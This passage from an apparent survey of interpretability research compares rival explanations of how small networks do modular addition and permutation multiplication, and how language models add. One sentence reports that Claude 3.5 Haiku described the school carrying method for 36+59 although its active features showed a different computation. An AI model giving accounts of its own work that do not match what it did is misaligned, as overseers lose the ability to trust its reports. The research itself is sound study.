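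Several of the same researchers went further in a December 2025 paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that networks with fixed and with ordinary attention implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock doesn't occur naturally.

They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, they took the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and examined their inputs to the ReLU. In both networks, two principal components, the directions along which the values vary most, explained over 99% of the variance. A Clock would also need only two dimensions, but the shape that the input pairs (a, b) form in them separates the theories. A Clock puts every pair on the rim of a circle, at the angle of a + b. In both networks, the pairs were spread over a disc, as the sum of two points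 on a circle would be.

Their theorem explains where the disc comes from. If a simple neuron has equal phases, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

Every neuron in the group is therefore a mixture of the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of the summed points. If the phases differ, the neurons mix four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These describe a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for a and another for b. The theorem assumes that:

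- all the neurons in the group are simple;
- the phases for a and for b have the same probability distribution, which is plausible because a + b = b + a;
- the phases vary over a continuous range and are not stuck at a few values.

The Clock is impossible under these assumptions, mostly because the first requires simple neurons. A simple neuron adds a function of a to a function of b, so it cannot multiply them before the ReLU. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons fit the trained network, not on the theorem. Training does not guarantee simple neurons either. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a lone neuron may instead die or memorise one entry of the addition table, although this is little evidence about networks with hundreds of neurons.

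The phases also affect the outputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that enough simple neurons with independent phases can solve the task if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Averaging over such neurons gives the Clock's formula, which doesn't depend on a − b, so a network may have a Clock's logits without multiplying before the ReLU. If each neuron's two input phases are equal, the same calculation gives the Pizza's formula, including its extra factor that depends on a − b. The output phase is then double the input phase, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports this doubling in trained networks.

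Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that have no attention layer and receive the two points side by side. These networks form a torus and, like the supposed Clock, have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. The two measures seem to track whether the phases are equal, not whether the network multiplies.

### How similar are the networks?

To compare populations of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded the input pair (a, b) that activates each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair has a = b. They then compared the distributions of these pairs between types using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. They did the same for the measures of Zhong and colleagues.

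| Types compared | Most exciting pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Fixed attention and no attention, points added | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary attention and no attention, points added | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| No attention, points added and points side by side | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column, but they still differ. All the differences are statistically significant, though with samples this large even very small differences can be. The distance in gradient symmetricity is not small, although Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe it that way. It is also hard to interpret, because the second row shows an even larger distance between two types that can only add before the ReLU. Since Zhong and colleagues found Pizzas in networks with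 ordinary attention, comparing networks by type may also mix the two algorithms.

Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention do contain a term in a + b before the ReLU, as a Clock would. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linear step, too weak to produce this term in all the neurons. The evidence therefore counts against the pure Clock as a description of these networks, but multiplication may still make a small contribution.

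They also examined deeper networks by counting holes in the shapes that the activations form. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and encloses a space. With either kind of attention, the first layer's activations mostly formed discs. Activations in later layers formed discs or circles. The method can miss small holes, and networks may produce the same shape through different calculations.

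### When do two algorithms count as the same?

Whether the Clock and Pizza networks match depends on how much detail the comparison includes:

| What is compared | Do the networks match? |
| --- | --- |
| Answers | yes |
| Narrowing down the answer with several frequencies | yes |
| Shape of the inputs to first-layer neurons of one frequency | yes, a disc in both |
| Dependence of the right answer's logit on a − b | no |
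| Response to moving one number's point | no |

The disc is an observation of one layer on the 3,481 possible inputs. Gradients are closer to an intervention, because they describe what happens when a point moves to a position that no number occupies. Two networks may form the same disc on every real input and still respond differently to such a change, for instance because it also alters the attention weights in only one of them. The shared disc therefore refutes the claim that the first layer of the Clock network receives a circle, but it doesn't establish that the two networks use the same algorithm.

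Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group even the torus with the disc, because adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles produces the disc. The two differ by the standard that separated the two XOR formulas. The torus preserves which number came first, so a researcher could patch the first number's coordinates without changing the second's. This isn't possible on the disc, which gives 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 the same point and has no separate coordinates for each number.

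Later papers haven't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the unified account but still describes the Clock and the Pizza as multiple solutions to the same task. Both descriptions can be true, since the two could share a template but implement it differently.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to compare two networks without first finding either one's algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, Congruity, works as follows:

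1. Make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means that a linear map can convert each set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should win only about half of the comparisons, and the score is 1. If the variant always wins, the score is 0.

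Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so two sorting algorithms can differ in detail and still be much more alike than a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm.

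Sun and Toneva also tested language models on the task with two names, where earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This result agrees with the earlier research but isn't fully independent of it, because they used the known circuits to decide which parts to change.

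Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations limit how different two interpretations can be, but the limit loosens as each interpretation allows a wider variety of networks. This matters for the dispute over the disc because a broad template like the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem allows many networks, so similar activations are weak evidence that two networks share anything more specific. They also argue that equivalence has no useful meaning until someone specifies the level of detail.

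None of their three applications is modular addition. Congruity would probably distinguish the torus from the disc, because a linear map can turn the torus into the disc but can't turn the disc back into the torus. The result is harder to predict for the networks with fixed and ordinary attention, and researchers would first have to establish which parts of each network they can change without altering its algorithm.

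## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of one network

Two groups of researchers trained the same kind of small network to multiply permutations and came to different conclusions about which algorithm it had learned. A third group then found that each had described part of a larger mechanism.

### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation rearranges a fixed set of objects. For three objects, 213 is the permutation that sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 in place. We multiply two permutations by applying one after the other, starting with the one on the right. The product 213 · 132 sends 3 first to 2 and then to 1, and the full result is 231. The order matters, since 132 · 213 is 312.

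The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5. A group is a set with a multiplication, an identity that changes nothing, and an inverse for every member that undoes it. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as H5, the 24 permutations that leave 5 in place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying H5 on the left gives five cosets, one for each place a permutation can send 5. Multiplying on the right also gives five, one for each object a permutation can send to 5. The even permutations, which consist of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup, and the odd permutations are its only other coset.

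A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the members. For permutations, we can put a 1 in row i and column j if the permutation sends j to i, and 0 everywhere else. With slashes between the rows, 213 · 132 = 231 becomes:

(0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1) · (1 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 1 0) = (0 0 1 / 1 0 0 / 0 1 0)

None of these matrices changes a vector whose entries are all equal. Leaving out that direction gives smaller matrices, called the standard representation, which are 2-by-2 for three objects and 4-by-4 for five. The 2-by-2 matrices rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle, permuting its corners. The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations.

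### The matrix theory

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of permutations in S5. In effect, the network looks up 128 numbers for the left permutation x and another 128 for the right permutation y. It adds the two lists, applies a ReLU to each sum, and uses the 128 results to compute a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. According to their theory, it finds the product in three steps:

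1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of some representation ρ.
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. It scores each possible answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)·ρ(z⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and it is largest for the identity matrix, which comes up when z = xy.

In the standard representation, this score is one less than the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The Fourier account of modular addition is a special case, because rotating a point means multiplying it by a 2-by-2 matrix.

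Chughtai and colleagues had four lines of evidence:

- Logits: the traces for the standard and sign representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only this part lowered the loss by 70%.
- Weights: the numbers that the network looks up for x and y are almost entirely combinations of the entries of these two representations' matrices. The same combinations account for 94% of the variance in the output weights.
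- Activations: 119 neurons use the standard representation, seven use the sign and two are always off. From the part of the activations that depends only on xy, the researchers recovered the standard matrices of xy with almost no error.
- Ablations: removing that part for the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while guessing gives 4.79. Removing the parts that depend on x alone or y alone made no difference.

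The second step has the weakest support. Chughtai and colleagues showed how the neurons multiply only for the sign representation. If s and t are the signs of x and y, four neurons are enough:

s·t = ½ [ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)]

They expected the network to multiply the 4-by-4 matrices in a similar way, but they did not work out how.

### The coset theory

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six objects. They examined what each neuron receives from x and from y before the ReLU. Almost every neuron received only a few different values, one for each coset of some subgroup. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could compare each neuron with every subgroup. For the vast majority of neurons, the variation within cosets was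 less than a millionth of the total.

Their main example is a neuron that uses the subgroups H1 and H5, which leave 1 and 5 in place, respectively. Let p be the object that x sends to 1, and q the place where y sends 5.

| p or q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input from x, given p | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from y, given q | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two inputs add up to 2(q − p), which is 0 exactly when p = q. In that case y sends 5 to q and x sends q on to 1, so the product xy sends 5 to 1. For example, if y sends 5 to 2 and x sends 2 to 1, the inputs are −2 and 2. (Stander and colleagues describe these products as sending 1 to 5, because they multiply lists of positions. With functions applied from right to left, it is 5 to 1.)

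The ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the neuron outputs 0 for 15 of the 25 combinations of p and q, although only five of them make the product send 5 to 1. Adding a second neuron with both inputs reversed makes the combined output 2·|q − p|, which is 0 only for those five. When either neuron is active, the output weights favour answers that do not send 5 to 1. With neurons for all 25 statements of the form "the product sends j to i", the network can rule out every wrong answer.

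### Reading the same evidence again

Stander and colleagues argue that coset neurons would produce most of the evidence for the matrix theory, and that the rest of that evidence is unsound.

The coset explanation supposes that the network scores an answer z by the number of cosets that contain both z and xy. For the cosets "sends j to i", this is the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place. The trace for the standard representation is that number minus 1, so the logits will correlate with the trace whether or not the network multiplies matrices.

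The weights follow from the table above. The first row of x's matrix has its 1 in column p, so the input from x is a combination of the entries in that row, with weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Since these weights add up to 0, the input is also a combination of entries of the standard representation. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that a function that is constant on a subgroup's cosets can contain only certain irreducible representations. For subgroups like H5, these are the standard and the trivial representations.

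For the activations, they report that they found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. But the part that depends only on xy does not require any. If we average the example neuron over all pairs with the same product, the result is 0 when the product sends 5 to 1 and 2 when it doesn't. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, that is one entry of the product's matrix, and the neurons for the other 24 statements supply the other entries. The neuron's variance also divides up much as it does in the network of Chughtai and colleagues:

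| Share of variance that depends on | x alone | y alone | xy alone | none of these alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons using the standard representation | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| The H1 and H5 neuron, by calculation | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |

This agreement doesn't favour cosets either. The share for the sum was also about 12% in networks that add modulo 113. The numbers modulo 113 form a group with a prime number of members, so it has no subgroups for coset neurons to use.

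The ablations don't distinguish between the theories because both attribute the computation to the same weights. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 98% and 99% in the other two.

They also present evidence that the matrix theory does not explain. Neurons that detect the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, whereas neurons that detect cosets of related subgroups have a correlation of about 0, even though they often use the same representation. Some networks also use the same subgroup with different representations. Under the matrix theory, these would be different circuits, although they behave identically.

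### Interventions on 128 networks

Besides observing the networks, Stander and colleagues changed them and compared the results with what coset neurons should do. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied Alpaca.) Coset neurons are impossible in those networks because 53 is prime.

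| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the inputs from x and y | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of x's input | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign of y's input | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
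| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

Coset neurons explain all the results for S5. Flipping both signs turns 2(q − p) into 2(p − q), which is 0 in the same cases. Flipping only x's input gives 2(p + q − 6), which is 0 mostly in the wrong cases. Taking the absolute value lets one neuron replace two. Noise that raises the inputs does more harm because it activates neurons that should output 0.

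However, none of these tests excludes the matrix theory. If ρ(x) changes sign, so does the product ρ(x)ρ(y), and the right answer goes from the highest score to the lowest. If both matrices change sign, the product stays the same. The matrix theory therefore also predicts 0% and 100%. Swapping the inputs should harm any network for which the order matters, and it harmed even the networks that add.

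Stander and colleagues rely most on the effect of the absolute value, which they call a strange property that the matrix theory does not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. ReLU(u) equals half of u plus half of |u|, and the halves of u cancel out across the neurons. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles what remains, which makes an already accurate network more confident. When the loss is this small, doubling the logits roughly squares it. The square of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ is about 4 × 10⁻¹², so the doubling explains most of the drop in loss. Evidence for the matrix theory also supports this explanation. Half of u consists of a term for x and a term for y, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that removing such terms makes no difference.

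The observation that led to the coset theory is better evidence for it. A neuron receives almost exactly the same input for every permutation in a coset, so we already know that swapping one for another would barely affect the neuron. This rules out any version of the matrix theory in which each neuron freely mixes the 16 entries of a standard matrix, since most such mixtures vary within cosets. But the matrix theory never specified the mixtures, so the finding adds a missing detail to the theory more than it refutes it.

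### A mechanism that includes both

Wu and colleagues noticed that the neurons fit both descriptions and looked for the reason. The matrices in a group's representation rearrange the vectors in some sets without producing any new ones. They call such a set a ρ-set. For the permutations of three objects, the corners of the triangle form a ρ-set. For the standard representation of S5, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions do. Wu and colleagues found that the network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set.

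For the standard representation, we can write their mechanism without matrices. The circuit uses five numbers, v1 to v5, and has one neuron for each pair (i, j):

neuron (i, j) = ReLU(v_p − v_q), where x sends p to i and y sends j to q

The example neuron is for i = 1 and j = 5, with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The output weights penalise every answer that sends j to i, in proportion to this neuron's activation. Each answer z sends five objects somewhere, so five neurons contribute to its penalty.

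If z is the right answer, then p = q in all five neurons, and the penalty is 0. If z is wrong, p and q still each run through all five objects, so the five differences v_p − v_q add up to 0. As long as v1 to v5 are all different, some of these differences are not 0, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer has a penalty.

With three objects and the numbers 2, 0 and −2, the penalties for 213 · 132 are:

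| Possible answer | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The right answer, 231, is the only one without a penalty. In the matrix theory, the trace gives the answers 132, 213 and 321 the same score, because each agrees with 231 about one object. In the table, 321 has twice the penalty of the other two. Traces would therefore not explain all the variance in the logits this mechanism produces. Chughtai and colleagues found such unexplained variance in their network, but they also found that the network didn't need that part of the logits.

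On this account, the matrix theory correctly identifies where the neurons' inputs come from, but the ReLUs compare pairs of numbers rather than multiply matrices. The coset theory correctly describes what makes a neuron output 0. It doesn't specify which numbers the neurons use, whether different neurons use the same ones, or what the output weights should be, and a poor choice would make the network inaccurate. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since the cosets of most subgroups allow several. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input uses a single representation and is constant on each coset exactly when it comes from a ρ-set.

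Their account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign, even though both consist of 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, while the product needs ten vectors and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which none of their 50 networks learned, would need 400 neurons.

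### Turning a theory into a proof

The coset theory had passed every intervention, so Wu and colleagues used a different kind of test, compact proofs. A compact proof uses a theory to guarantee that a network's accuracy is at least some value, with less computation than running the network on every input. Researchers had first tried this on small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. For the third account, the procedure is:

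1. Label each neuron with its representation and its pair of vectors, and build an idealised network that follows the theory exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network. The penalty for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the margin is the same for all pairs x and y, and one run is enough.
3. Compare the weights of the two networks to limit how much their logits can differ for each pair.
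4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly.

A false theory can't produce a false guarantee. If the idealised network differs too much from the real one, the limit in the third step is large and few pairs pass the fourth. Wu and colleagues tried the method on 100 networks trained on S5:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
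| --- | --- | --- |
| Running all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset theory | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without a known deviation | 91.7% | not given separately |

They give no separate figure for the matrix theory, which doesn't specify what the ReLUs should do. The coset theory does allow an idealised network, but it leaves so much unspecified that the program has to use the worst case for the rest. The resulting margin was above 0, but never larger than the possible error.

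The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. In many of the networks at 0%, the neurons did not share one set of numbers v1 to v5, or some pairs had no neuron. These networks still use single representations and detect cosets, but nobody fully understands how they get their answers. Networks whose neurons did not share the numbers also tended to have higher loss and larger weights, so Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck at a poor solution. For the group of even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks deviated from the theory.

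### What a guarantee says about implementation

Strictly speaking, a compact proof shows only that a network is accurate, which we can also find out by running every input. It is also evidence for a theory because it saves time by comparing the network's weights with those of an idealised network that has the same neurons. A high guarantee therefore means that the real network's weights are close to what the theory prescribes.

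More than one theory can get the same high guarantee. The description with penalties and the description with ρ-sets would get the same guarantee because they prescribe the same weights. On most views these two are the same mechanism, but a proof also couldn't separate two descriptions that people consider different if they prescribed the same weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values compact proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, and simplicity could rank such descriptions if one allowed a shorter proof.

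A low guarantee is weak evidence against a theory because the fault may lie in how someone translated the theory into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been stricter than necessary. They consider proofs and interventions complementary, because a failed intervention can refute a theory and a high guarantee supports one, while a successful intervention or a low guarantee is little evidence either way. When they tried to guarantee a low loss instead of a high accuracy, they got no meaningful result, even for ρ-sets.

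The method is also hard to apply to larger models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that people must write each proof by hand. The paper explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to split a model's activations into simpler features, but it still lacks a formal proof for part of the model it studied.

Later work on the mechanism has mostly supported the role of representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. They also prove that the neuron uses it as Wu and colleagues had observed, by applying the matrix to one fixed vector and measuring the result along another. Their theorem covers any finite group, but only for networks that square their inputs instead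 of applying a ReLU and that train on the full multiplication table. It also doesn't require the vectors to come from a ρ-set, the condition that makes neurons detect cosets, so it doesn't explain why the trained ReLU networks respond to cosets.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that two-layer networks trained to multiply longer sequences learn one representation at a time. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix theory to modular multiplication in which some numbers have no inverse. Chughtai and colleagues had believed that no theory of representations existed for this kind of task.

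## Addition in language models: trigonometry or heuristics?

Unlike the networks in the last two sections, which learned only one task, language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text. Many can complete "36+59=" in a single step. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three groups of researchers published different theories of how they do it. In one theory the model uses rotations on circles, in another it applies a large collection of simple rules, and in the third it calculates the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. The theories are more compatible than they look, but nobody has yet established how a model combines the two numbers.

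### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, which has the simplest MLP layers of the three.

GPT-J's activations for a number contain waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a part that grows steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this representation a helix, because a point that circles while moving forward traces one. Their formula for a number a has nine terms: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

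According to their theory, attention copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. They propose that the model combines the helices with the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. For 36+59:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
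| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 | rough size |

As in modular addition, one circle isn't reliable enough, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100. The circles with shorter periods separate neighbours clearly but put 85, 95 and 105 in the same positions. With all four waves weighted equally, 95 scores 4, 85 scores 3.8 and 94 only 1.1. This fits GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so a failure to carry is an unlikely cause.

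Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a prompt, patching in a representation of the original number, and measuring how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table gives the result at the best layer for each kind of representation.

| Patched representation | Rise in logit | Share of the full effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J's own activations | 8.34 | 100% |
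| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

The helix did better than the nine principal components, although these capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can. It also did better on numbers the researchers left out when fitting it. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

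The evidence on the neurons is less complete. GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of its neurons were set to their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these remaining neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved about 75% of the performance. But a formula that already contains a + b can't explain how the model computed a + b. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock requires, but they couldn't isolate this step. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, which they think likely uses a modified algorithm.

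### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had come to a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. For Llama3-8B, their main example, they used problems with numbers and answers up to 1,000.

Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last token and that the MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. In each of these layers, 200 neurons, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to do this. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns. Some neurons are active when the answer falls within a certain range, others when a number is even or has a particular digit. Many directly raise the logits of answers that fit their pattern.

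Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model adds using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For 36+59, one neuron might boost every answer from 90 to 99, another every odd answer, and another every multiple of 5. Each neuron also boosts several wrong answers, but 95 is the only answer that all three boost.

A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of pattern. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit the pattern, so a matched neuron may still deviate from the pattern quite often.

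The researchers then removed one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the removed type, and by less on prompts that didn't. They also removed neurons separately for each prompt, choosing only those whose patterns the prompt matched. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose patterns the prompt didn't match.

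These controls show that the patterns predict where a neuron matters. They are weaker evidence against the helix, because a neuron that follows a wave would also matter most where the wave is high. The heuristics theory explains mistakes less well. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

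### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced the answer to a given prompt. For 36+59, they found two main paths:

- Rough size: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
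- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The model doesn't need to carry a digit, because the last digit and the rough estimate together determine the answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The features active when it produced 95 didn't match this description.

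The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table, with features for particular pairs such as 6 and 9. An ordinary neuron can't detect a sum without this step, because it adds the contributions of the two numbers before applying its cut-off. If it is active for 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because its inputs for the first two sums add up to the same total as its inputs for the other two.

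In companion work, the same team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the 8 is the last digit of 9+9. The same reasoning suggests that suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

A more convincing test used a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. Claude predicted the year 1995 (1959 + 36), using the feature for 6+9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9+9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature therefore contributes to addition even when the prompt doesn't look like a sum.

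They did not report how much of Claude's accuracy on addition the two paths reproduce. They say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes.

### Explaining part of an effect

No theory here accounts for everything the model does, and the scores measure different things. The 86% for the helix is a share of the change in one logit. Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, but they calculated this by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit and rescaling the result. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20, the ratio is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer. The 96% is also for the circuit before anyone had interpreted its neurons, so it doesn't measure how well the heuristics explain the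 model's performance.

Two high scores may be little help in deciding which theory is better, even if they are on the same scale. Suppose one theory recovers 86% of an effect and its rival recovers 80%. If these shares are additive, the theories have at least 66% of the effect in common, and that part can't favour either. The evidence that separates them is in the rest, which one or both leave unexplained.

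This remainder may be noise, or it may come from a mechanism that the theory leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of missing structure when they tested the helix on other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix recovered 66% of the full effect, compared with 85% for the nine principal components. For integer division by 5, the figures were 83% and 96%. GPT-J therefore stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't describe, and it might also use this when adding.

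*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a way to report partial explanations. A researcher may use different algorithms for different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained. This creates a trade-off between how accurately the algorithms describe the network and how many inputs they cover. An explanation that covers no inputs is perfectly accurate but has no content, so accuracy alone is not enough to rank rival theories.

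### Different models or different levels?

The helix and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the theories disagree. Such differences may still explain some of the disagreement. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models on addition from scratch and found that when the answer was a single token, the training procedure affected whether the models' representations of numbers formed circles. Many models also split numbers into several tokens and need further steps to put the digits together.

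A better explanation is that the theories often describe the same parts at different levels. A neuron that responds to odd sums follows a wave with period 2, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted into heuristics could therefore be the ones that build the helix of the sum.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computed 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 into February, although months form a circle of 12 in its activations and it could have added them modulo 12. The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate this addition in layer 18, and identified 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer, that contribute to the sum. The same neurons also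 contribute to ordinary addition and to answering questions about weekdays and hours.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and their combined output points to the sum's position on that circle. Individual neurons resemble heuristics, but as groups they produce the circles of the helix theory.

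| Change to layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| Remove the 28 neurons | 24% |
| Remove all the other MLP neurons | 86% |

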